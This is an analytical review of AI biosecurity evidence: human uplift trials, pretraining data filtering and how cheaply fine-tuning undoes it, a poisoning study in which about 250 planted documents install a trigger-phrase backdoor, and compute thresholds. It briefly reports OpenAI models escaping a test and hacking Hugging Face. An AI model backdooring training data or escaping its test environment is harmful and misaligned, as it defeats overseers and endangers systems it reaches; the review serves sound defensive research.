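Developers have mostly tested whether AI helps people write plans. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, credited only Anthropic with a trial involving people. The trial gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan.

Anthropic's later trials used people with more training. For the Mythos Preview card, biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for a difficult but published piece of virology. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make it fail. Anthropic had set the same task with two earlier models, so this is the closest published equivalent to a repeated uplift trial.

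| Model | Released | Participants | Days allowed | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, without a person | April 2026 | 5 runs | – | 4.0 |

Participants wrote worse procedures with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, and better ones with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6. There were so few participants that differences between them could explain much of this, and the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day. Every participant's procedure had critical failures, and Anthropic points out that even a perfect one would be hard to carry out. The five procedures the model wrote alone were about as good as those people wrote with its help, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found with novices.

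The series may have ended, since the Mythos 5 card no longer lists this trial among its evaluations. In one of the exercises the card describes instead, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a plant disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

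Anthropic reads this as a sign that the model removed the specialists' advantage. The result is consistent with that, but if the two kinds of team were equally good, two generalist teams would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. No team worked without AI, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The biologists were also not novices, and they only had to write a plan.

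### Turning a trial into a trend

Forecasters need the same trial repeated with each generation of models, keeping the tasks, the kind of participants and the time allowed the same. A researcher who worked on the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposes running such trials twice a year. Each result could show whether the cheaper question tests still predict what people can do. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial yet.

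The main statistical problem is the number of people. For an 80% chance of detecting a change, at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

By this formula, detecting a rise from 5% to 10% requires 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 432 people per group. A slightly fuller formula gives 435 per group, or about 870 in total, nearly six times as many as Active Site recruited.

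| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 2,210 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 20% | 72 |
| 12% | 27% (experts' forecast for the Active Site trial) | 106 |
| 19% | 40% (Active Site's planning assumption) | 66 |
| 55% | 69% (growing cells in the Active Site trial) | 199 |

The trial was about the right size for the effect its designers expected, but it was much too small in practice because novices found the work harder than the designers and expert forecasters had predicted. If the true effect on the core tasks is close to the combined estimate of 1.42, AI would raise a 5% success rate to about 7%, and confirming that would take a trial with more than 4,000 people.

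Detecting a change in uplift between two separate trials takes even more people. Suppose novices with and without AI both succeed 5% of the time in the first year, but AI raises the rate to 10% in the second. The uncertainties of all four success rates add up, so each group needs about 730 people. A single trial in which half the novices use last year's model and half use this year's would need only 430 people per group to detect a rise from 5% to 10%, and nothing else would differ between the groups. This works only while the old model is still available, which favours using open-weight models or making an agreement with the developer.

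The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate a trial with 870 people would cost almost $11 million, but METR says most of the costs are fixed, so the true figure should be lower. METR considers staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. Another problem is that four leading models came out during the trial, so any result describes models that are no longer the leading ones.

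Choosing a better outcome to measure could reduce the number of participants a trial needs. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the work into segments that each person can attempt even after failing an earlier one. Each participant then provides several results, and researchers can see which segments AI helps with. They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, but these suit a small trial only if AI makes a large difference. If nobody in the control group succeeds, detecting a 20% success rate in the AI group takes about 31 people per group, while detecting a 5% rate takes about 150. Romero-Severson and colleagues would give up formal hypothesis tests and instead describe in detail how people use AI. This can explain why AI helped, but forecasters still need enough participants to estimate a success rate.

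### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that is hard to put into words. People disagree about how much of it a misuser needs and whether AI can provide it.

The strongest evidence that the skill barrier is high comes from state weapons programmes. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a Soviet weapon designed at one institute and sent to another site for production. The second site had detailed instructions and samples but took five years to make the weapon. It needed the original scientists to work alongside its staff, then years of testing to adapt the process to local conditions. Some of the necessary knowledge was shared across the team and was lost when its members separated. The paper argues that AI-generated instructions have the same limits as the Soviet documents and that a novice can't recognise errors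 in what the AI produces.

Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn through supervised practice. Its main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and a staff that included doctors and microbiologists. The cult tried to spread a disease from a rooftop but harmed nobody, because it had made mistakes at several stages.

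These cases show that documents, money and general training are not always enough. But historians selected the cases, and both predate AI models that can answer questions as work proceeds. The Soviet site was also trying to produce a weapon for a state. Someone with a smaller aim may need to master fewer stages, so they would not necessarily face as long a delay as the Soviet site did.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, that tacit knowledge should not all be treated as one barrier. They estimate that a beginner needs days to learn basic manual techniques with supervision, or weeks without it; weeks to months to learn to carry out a full procedure; months to years to learn to adapt one to local conditions; and years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for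 novices, but say that the simplest forms of misuse require only the basic skills. Many people already have those skills, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

The Active Site trial supports part of their case. More than half of the internet group grew cells without a mentor or AI, although growing cells is often given as an example of work that requires a mentor. This result weakens the claim that basic laboratory skills are hard to acquire. However, very few participants completed the whole sequence, which fits the view that combining many steps is much harder than doing any one of them.

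Others argue that AI can put much of this know-how into words. Anthropic has suggested that advanced models could supply knowledge that is otherwise tacit. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on making a live virus, and warn that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. Their evidence comes from conversations with the models, so it addresses the quality of the advice but not whether a novice could follow it. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues supports their view better, because it traces laboratory failures to bad advice that newer models no longer give.

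On present evidence, AI has clearly reduced the expertise needed to find information, answer specialist questions and write a procedure. No study has shown a comparable reduction in the expertise needed to finish a long piece of laboratory work, but the one sizeable trial was too small to rule out a doubling of novices' success rate, and it used models that are now more than a year old. If novices with current models completed the core tasks far more often than novices without them, both sides would mostly agree that hand skill and teamwork are a weaker barrier than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Olvera believe.

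Automation could also lower the skill requirement. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents can begin to operate specialised biological software for a user. Robots may eventually take over much of the handwork, and Olvera reports that even the most sceptical experts interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to make expertise easier to transfer eventually. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and fixed some breakdowns, and its published experiments involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells. Turner notes that the work did not measure how much such a laboratory would help a novice.

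## Removing dangerous material from training data

Much of the help that AI gives novices in biology is specialist knowledge, which a model learns from its training text. A developer can limit this help by data filtering, which means removing selected material from the training set so that the model learns neither the material nor the capabilities that depend on it.

Filtering matters most for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can remove the refusals and other safeguards its developer added after training, often with very little work. To add knowledge the model never had, they must find the missing material and train the model on it. Filtering therefore works only while that material is hard to find or a large amount of it is needed.

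### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of either ordinary or filtered text. The filter first searched each document for a list of specialist terms and let through the 92% that contained few or none. A small classifier then judged the rest, a step that took less than 1% of the compute used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document flagged by the term search, more than 8% of the collection.

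To measure the effect, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. A model could score 46% just by choosing the longest of the four answers, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense. All the models were weak by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filter would work on a leading model.

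The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant scientific text. They report that the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training (a step is one adjustment of the weights), which used 305 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

### Tamper resistance as an input requirement

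This result can be read as an input requirement, meaning the least further training that restores the unfiltered model's score. The figure here is around 305 million tokens in 2025, but it is unclear whether the true requirement is higher or lower. O'Brien and colleagues describe it as an amount the models resisted, which would make it a lower bound. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat it as enough for recovery, which would make it an upper bound.

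On either reading, the compute is small. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the further training took

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3.05 × 10^8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP

or about 0.06% of the original training. Maiwald and colleagues price it at about $50 of rented chips.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that compute is a weak obstacle, because anybody who can run a hundred training steps can run several thousand. They think good data may be a stronger one. The research materials they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous collection could be harder to assemble. But once one person has compiled and shared such a collection, the next user would need to spend only about $50.

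Filtering training data sets larger models back more. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents. With token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th of the compute. Both gaps grew with model size, but restoring the knowledge took a smaller share of the original training compute in larger models.

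Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also filtered out medical text and added a second defence, suppression. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted the tokens of medical text that each model needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Increase |
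|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3-fold |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4-fold |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14-fold |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20-fold |

With filtering alone, the requirement did not grow between the smallest model and the largest, which was nine times its size. Suppression raised it twentyfold at the largest size, where Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler setting than in the other rows. Even then, training on 2.09 million tokens takes a single H100 about half a minute. These figures are far below 305 million probably because predicting general medical text is easier than answering specialised questions, so the two studies' results can't be plotted on one curve.

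A forecaster would need two series of measurements. For the first, researchers would keep one filtered model fixed and record each year the fewest tokens, least compute and least money anyone had needed to restore the removed knowledge. They can do this because O'Brien and colleagues have published their models. These minimums can only fall, and the rate of the fall would show how quickly a released safeguard weakens. For the second, researchers would apply each year's best filter to a new model of fixed ability to see whether defences are improving.

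### What filtering leaves in place

A filtered model can still use information supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked each one with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. Circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of chosen topics, stopped models from using the passage, but none of the defences tested withstood further training combined with a supplied passage.

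O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. But a model that searches and reads hundreds of papers for its user may add more, since finding and sorting sources may be a large part of what novices gain from AI. For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends combining filtering with other defences, though it rates filtering among the most durable available. It adds that researchers don't yet know which training content leads to which capabilities.

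Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Models that other researchers trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise facts come from a few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on particular facts. Hacking is also difficult to filter, because much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming, which no developer wants to remove.

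Developers may also have a commercial reason to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied filters that remove low-quality text and found that, with enough compute, using no filter works best. The study didn't cover dangerous text, which is a much smaller share of the total. But if developers run short of text, they will have more reason to choose a safety filter that removes only documents a classifier confirms are dangerous over one that removes 8% of all documents.

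### Models of proteins and genomes

Some biological models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of text. They are smaller than leading language models, and their developers usually publish the weights. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, excluded many viral proteins from the training data for its open version. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models did worse on virus-related tasks as a result. Further training on excluded data later improved Evo 2's predictions for human viruses, but there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability returned.

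Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison with their own protein models, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral sequences, and this effect grew with model size. Performance on other proteins was almost unchanged. Restoring the lost performance took 4.1 to 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP for a model with 650 million parameters. The largest model took 14 to 24 × 10^18 FLOP, which costs $47 to $79. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model a hundred times larger would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000. That projection relies on very few data points, and the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

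Larger protein models needed more tokens of further training, whereas in Glarou and Jaggi's filtered language models the number stayed flat as size increased. The larger protein models learned more from each step of that training, but filtering had set them back further. Whether a filter protects large models better than small ones may therefore depend on the subject and the type of model.

The dollar figures leave out the cost of finding data, which is reasonable because most viral sequences are public. They also describe success at prediction, and nobody has established how that relates to the ability to cause harm. At 650 million parameters, filtering mainly affected the viral families whose data the researchers had removed, so the model did not readily generalise from the other families to those. This result favours data controls, because it means that withholding data on a family could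 work if the data were not already public.

### Grading new biological data by risk

Published sequences cannot be recalled (Axios, *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026), so the leading proposal covers only data that scientists have not yet produced. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues proposed it in *Science* (*Biological data governance in an age of AI*, 2026), and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sets out the details. The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from them.

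| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | anything not listed below | open |
| 1 | general patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | managed, with records of use |
| 2 | traits of animal viruses, such as which species they infect | verified identity |
| 3 | traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread | approval of each use |
| 4 | changes that make such viruses more dangerous | screening in advance |

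At the two highest levels, the data would stay in a secure computing facility. Researchers would send their programs to the data, and only checked results would leave. Facilities would also block the export of weights trained on the most hazardous data, because a published model could reveal much of what the restriction protects. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind both private and publicly funded laboratories. *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with one of the proposal's authors, puts the restricted share at about 1% of biological data.

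The levels are based on the assumption that models need both viral sequences and measurements of what viruses do to gain the most dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses thrive. If models can infer enough from public sequences, restricting new measurements will achieve less, and the levels will need revision.

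The case for open science is also strong. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes American guidance for federally funded research that treats data as a public good and favours openness while protecting sensitive material. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a writer who otherwise praises Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal asks how it would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. The proposal would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But someone must recognise the outbreak first, and vaccine research also uses data about related viruses from earlier years.

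Restricting data can also delay legitimate research. Bloomfield and colleagues note that American committees can take months to consider requests for human genetic data, and that applicants have found some decisions arbitrary. They propose guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. Good biological data are already scarce outside a few areas, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026). That scarcity makes restrictions more effective, but it also leaves honest researchers with fewer alternatives to a restricted dataset. The scheme would also need the cooperation of every country with major biological laboratories, since one open copy anywhere would defeat it.

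### Training on a thousand examples

Developers once expected to need more than 100,000 examples to teach a language model difficult reasoning, but two projects in 2025 used about a hundredth as many. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 1,000 questions with worked answers, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. This training, combined with a method that made the model reason for longer, raised its score on a 30-problem mathematics competition from 8 correct answers to 17. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 examples, and its model scored 57.1% on problems from the same competition, compared with 6.5% for an earlier model trained on about a hundred times as many examples.

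Part of the saving comes from choosing examples well. Muennighoff and colleagues selected their thousand examples from 59,000, and training on the whole pool gave little further improvement. Ye and colleagues selected theirs from tens of millions of problems. *LIMR* (2025) found the same with reinforcement learning, where 1,389 selected examples did as well as the full 8,523. Later users of the published sets don't have to repeat the selection. More data can still help. A model trained on 800,000 examples solved about 22 of the 30 problems.

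Ye and colleagues argue that small training sets work only when the model already has the knowledge and needs to learn how to apply it. The *s1* data support this. Only 54% of the worked answers were correct, so the examples must have taught a way of reasoning more than mathematics. These results don't mean that a thousand examples can undo a good filter, because a good filter removes the knowledge itself. That is why O'Brien and colleagues needed hundreds of millions of tokens to undo theirs. If a filter misses much of the material, though, a small set might be enough to bring out what remains.

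### Synthetic data and distillation

Models can generate synthetic data to replace data that people would otherwise collect. Google's Gemini generated the worked answers in *s1*, so that project also used distillation. Distillation can teach a model a filtered subject only if the stronger model can answer questions on that subject and does not refuse to. One developer's filter therefore gives limited protection while another developer's unfiltered model answers the same questions. O'Brien and colleagues also tested synthetic data as a defence by adding false biology documents to the training text, but this did no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous material.

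The American and Chinese governments disagree about whether Chinese companies' large-scale distillation of American models was proper. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, in breach of the developers' terms and partly through intermediaries that hid who was asking. The agencies call distillation itself "legitimate and useful" but object to the scale, the targeting and the evasion. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026).

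It is harder to establish how much distillation lowered the firms' costs. The agencies say it shortened development and saved money, but their summary gives no amounts. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. Some of their details are inconsistent. For example, they list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Reuters quotes an American official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who consider it one reason among several.

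At an illustrative $15 per million tokens, ten billion tokens of output would cost $150,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model. The agencies advise American developers to look for unusual patterns of use and to make their models' answers less useful to suspected distillers. These measures raise the requirements for misuse without changing the training data, but only for models that are kept on a company's servers.

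### A requirement that stays flat as models grow

Poisoning a model means planting documents in its training data to make it misbehave. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of documents needed stays nearly the same as models get larger. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. The researchers, from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and tried to make each produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

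About 250 documents were enough for the attack at every model size tested, up to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the training text, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest. A forecaster who recorded only percentages would report a twentyfold fall, even though the number of documents needed had not changed. The experiment does not show whether that number stays flat beyond 13 billion parameters. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar attack.

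The result also suggests that filters can be risky even if they miss only a small share of documents. A filter that catches 99% of 100,000 dangerous documents leaves a thousand, and a larger model may learn just as much from them even though they are a smaller share of its training text. But a strange reaction to one phrase is far simpler to learn than a working knowledge of virology, so 250 is not an estimate of how many documents a model needs to learn a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford found that even an inaccurate classifier can filter effectively if developers set it to remove more text and train with enough compute.

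### Which data can stay out of reach

Someone who wants a withheld capability can get a copy of the data, produce the data again or find a substitute. The data requirement is the cheapest of these:

requirement = min(copy, remake, substitute)

Public text is almost free to copy, so if developers filter it out of a model's training data, a misuser can collect it again and train the model on it. That extra work delays unskilled users more than capable ones. Filtering uses less than 1% of training compute, so the delay may well be worthwhile, but it ends for everyone once someone shares a model with the missing knowledge restored. Withholding data does even less to prevent voice cloning and face swapping, which need only a few seconds of speech or one photograph.

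Data control works best for new laboratory measurements, because few copies exist and making more takes money, equipment and expertise. As a hypothetical example, suppose a dataset costs $2 million to produce, the cost falls by a factor of 1.4 each year, and a misuser can spend $100,000. The control then lasts log(20) / log(1.4), or about nine years. If the cost halves every year, it lasts a little over four. A single leak would end the protection, so the facility's security matters as much as the cost of the experiment.

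Substitutes for restricted data are the hardest to forecast. Better models may learn the same ability from public sequences, and automated laboratories may make measurements cheaper. Researchers could test whether public sequences are enough by training models with and without a restricted dataset every year or two and comparing them on the same task. Once the models perform equally well, the restriction no longer keeps that ability out of reach, even if nobody has leaked the data.

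## Legal thresholds on training compute

Controls on dangerous training data are mostly still proposals, but several governments already impose legal duties on developers who train a model with more than a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. The main laws allow training above their thresholds, but the developer must tell a regulator or the public about the model, and usually must also test it and report serious incidents.

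### What each threshold triggers

| Law | Threshold in FLOP | Other condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | none | notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | none | notify the government, report how the weights are protected, share results of safety tests |
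| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | $500 million in yearly revenue | publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours |

President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has since joined California and New York in passing a law on frontier models.

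Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the Act contains no formula for doing so.

At $3 per H100-hour and 40% of the chip's ordinary peak speed, a training run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $200,000, one of 10^25 about $20 million and one of 10^26 about $200 million. The American order set a lower threshold for biology, 10^23 FLOP, because specialised models are smaller. Even so, training the protein predictor AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of that threshold.

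### The case for compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends thresholds as a way to decide which models need closer scrutiny. More compute generally makes a model more capable, and therefore more dangerous if misused. A developer can estimate how much compute a model will use before training starts, and a company that rents out chips can check the amount without seeing the developer's code. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares small developers this scrutiny.

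No other measure has all these features. A regulator can't test a model's abilities until it is trained, or count its users until it is released. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to trigger notification and testing, and the test results to determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. They accept precautionary safeguards based on compute alone if the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary.

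Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that such thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. None of the laws includes a justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Small models also keep overtaking large ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion. Hooker adds that the laws don't fully specify how to count compute, so developers could manipulate the figure.

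These comparisons show that compute is a bad way to rank models from different years. Heim and Koessler accept this and call compute an imperfect proxy for risk. The two sides disagree mainly about how often a compute-based filter will miss a dangerous model, which depends on how fast the compute needed for dangerous abilities falls.

Hooker's point about existing harms is harder to answer, because thresholds near 10^25 don't cover small models, which can leak memorised private data or produce toxic text. They also don't cover voice clones, face swaps or the campaigns that Puri studied. The thresholds can help only with harms that still require a very large model.

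Enforcement is weak at any threshold. Ansari finds that the EU, American and British systems all rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Chips that count their own operations could provide one, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would then take about four years for enough of them to reach users. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, it will have fallen at least 400-fold by then.

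### How long a threshold covers a capability

A threshold covers a capability only as long as every way of training a model with it takes more compute than the threshold. Let C be the compute the capability needs today, T the threshold and g the yearly factor by which the requirement falls. The requirement reaches the threshold after

t = ln(C / T) / ln(g)

years. The table uses the range of published estimates of g for language models.

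| Yearly fall, g | Years from 10^25 to 10^24 | Years from 10^25 to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

For a given g, the length of coverage depends only on the ratio C / T, so the middle column also shows how long the EU threshold would cover a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The same column shows that lowering a threshold tenfold, from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, would add about two years of coverage if g is 3 and one year if g is 10. Lowering the threshold once therefore extends coverage only briefly at any plausible value of g.

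The formula assumes that g stays the same as runs get smaller. Many improvements help large runs more than small ones, as Davidson and others have noted, so the requirement may fall more slowly as it gets smaller. If it falls tenfold a year down to 10^24 and threefold a year after that, reaching 10^23 takes 3.1 years instead of two. The formula gives the date when a skilled developer could train the model under the threshold, which may be some time before anybody does.

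### Too many models above, dangerous ones below

As training budgets grow, more models cross a fixed compute threshold, including many that are no longer remarkable. Better methods also let developers build models below the threshold that would once have required compute far above it.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast the first trend. They assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that developers would keep dividing training compute between large and small models as they had from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

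| Models counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above each fixed threshold grows by more every year, which could overwhelm a small regulator. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and all the actual counts fell within its intervals. This is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from those years. Their database covers only notable models, so it probably undercounts, especially well below the frontier, but some of the models they count will never be sold in the EU or the United States.

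A regulator can't correct both errors by moving the threshold. Raising it removes ordinary models from the regulator's workload but also exempts more of the dangerous models that were trained efficiently. Lowering it has the opposite effects. Heim and Koessler list other reasons to move it in either direction. For example, evidence that models of a certain size are harmless would justify raising it, while growth in the number of capable attackers would justify lowering it.

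### What Anthropic disclosed

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have had to estimate it. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some frontier ones, were below 10^26 FLOP, many of them well below. Public estimates had typically been too high. Kumar and Manning relied on such estimates, so their counts of models above 10^26 FLOP may also be too high.

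The disclosure matters most for calculating how long a threshold will cover a capability. If a capability needs 5 × 10^25 FLOP rather than the 5 × 10^26 outsiders assumed, a threshold of 10^25 covers it for 1.5 years instead of 3.6 when the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year (g = 3), and for eight months instead of 20 when g is 10.

The level of the threshold is disputed. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models, and that relying on it left an incident at Hugging Face outside the rules. OpenAI's models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Anthropic had supported SB 53 with its 10^26 threshold as a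 starting point, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, opposes that figure. In October he warned that a draft bill with a 10^25 threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that on 30 November he also argued that 10^25 is about a hundredth of what leading models use. Kaplan's figures, published four days later, weaken this argument because they put some frontier models within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold. But Kumar and Manning's forecast supports his warning that the bill's reach would grow, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP will get cheaper as hardware improves. McCandlish expects the lower threshold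 to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, although a company of Anthropic's size can also handle the paperwork more easily than a start-up.

Anthropic's disclosure gave no figure for any single model, and "most" allows for exceptions. In the discussion under backslashN's note, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that the strongest Claude models did use more than 10^26 FLOP. If one of them took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods of 2026 are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. backslashN is more pessimistic and concludes that international agreements based on monitoring large clusters may already be missing clusters that matter. Deciding between these views would require training compute figures for particular models and tests of what each can do.

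### Training loss as an alternative

Kaplan was replying to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss has an advantage over FLOP because it measures the result of pre-training rather than the amount of computing. A developer who finds a more efficient method therefore reaches the limit sooner, instead of being able to train a better model within it.

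凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes three problems that Kaplan sees, using scores from an Anthropic index of general capability. One is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

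Another problem is that developers could change their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) playfully suggest in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly. They still favour the proposal, but think other ways of slowing development would work better.

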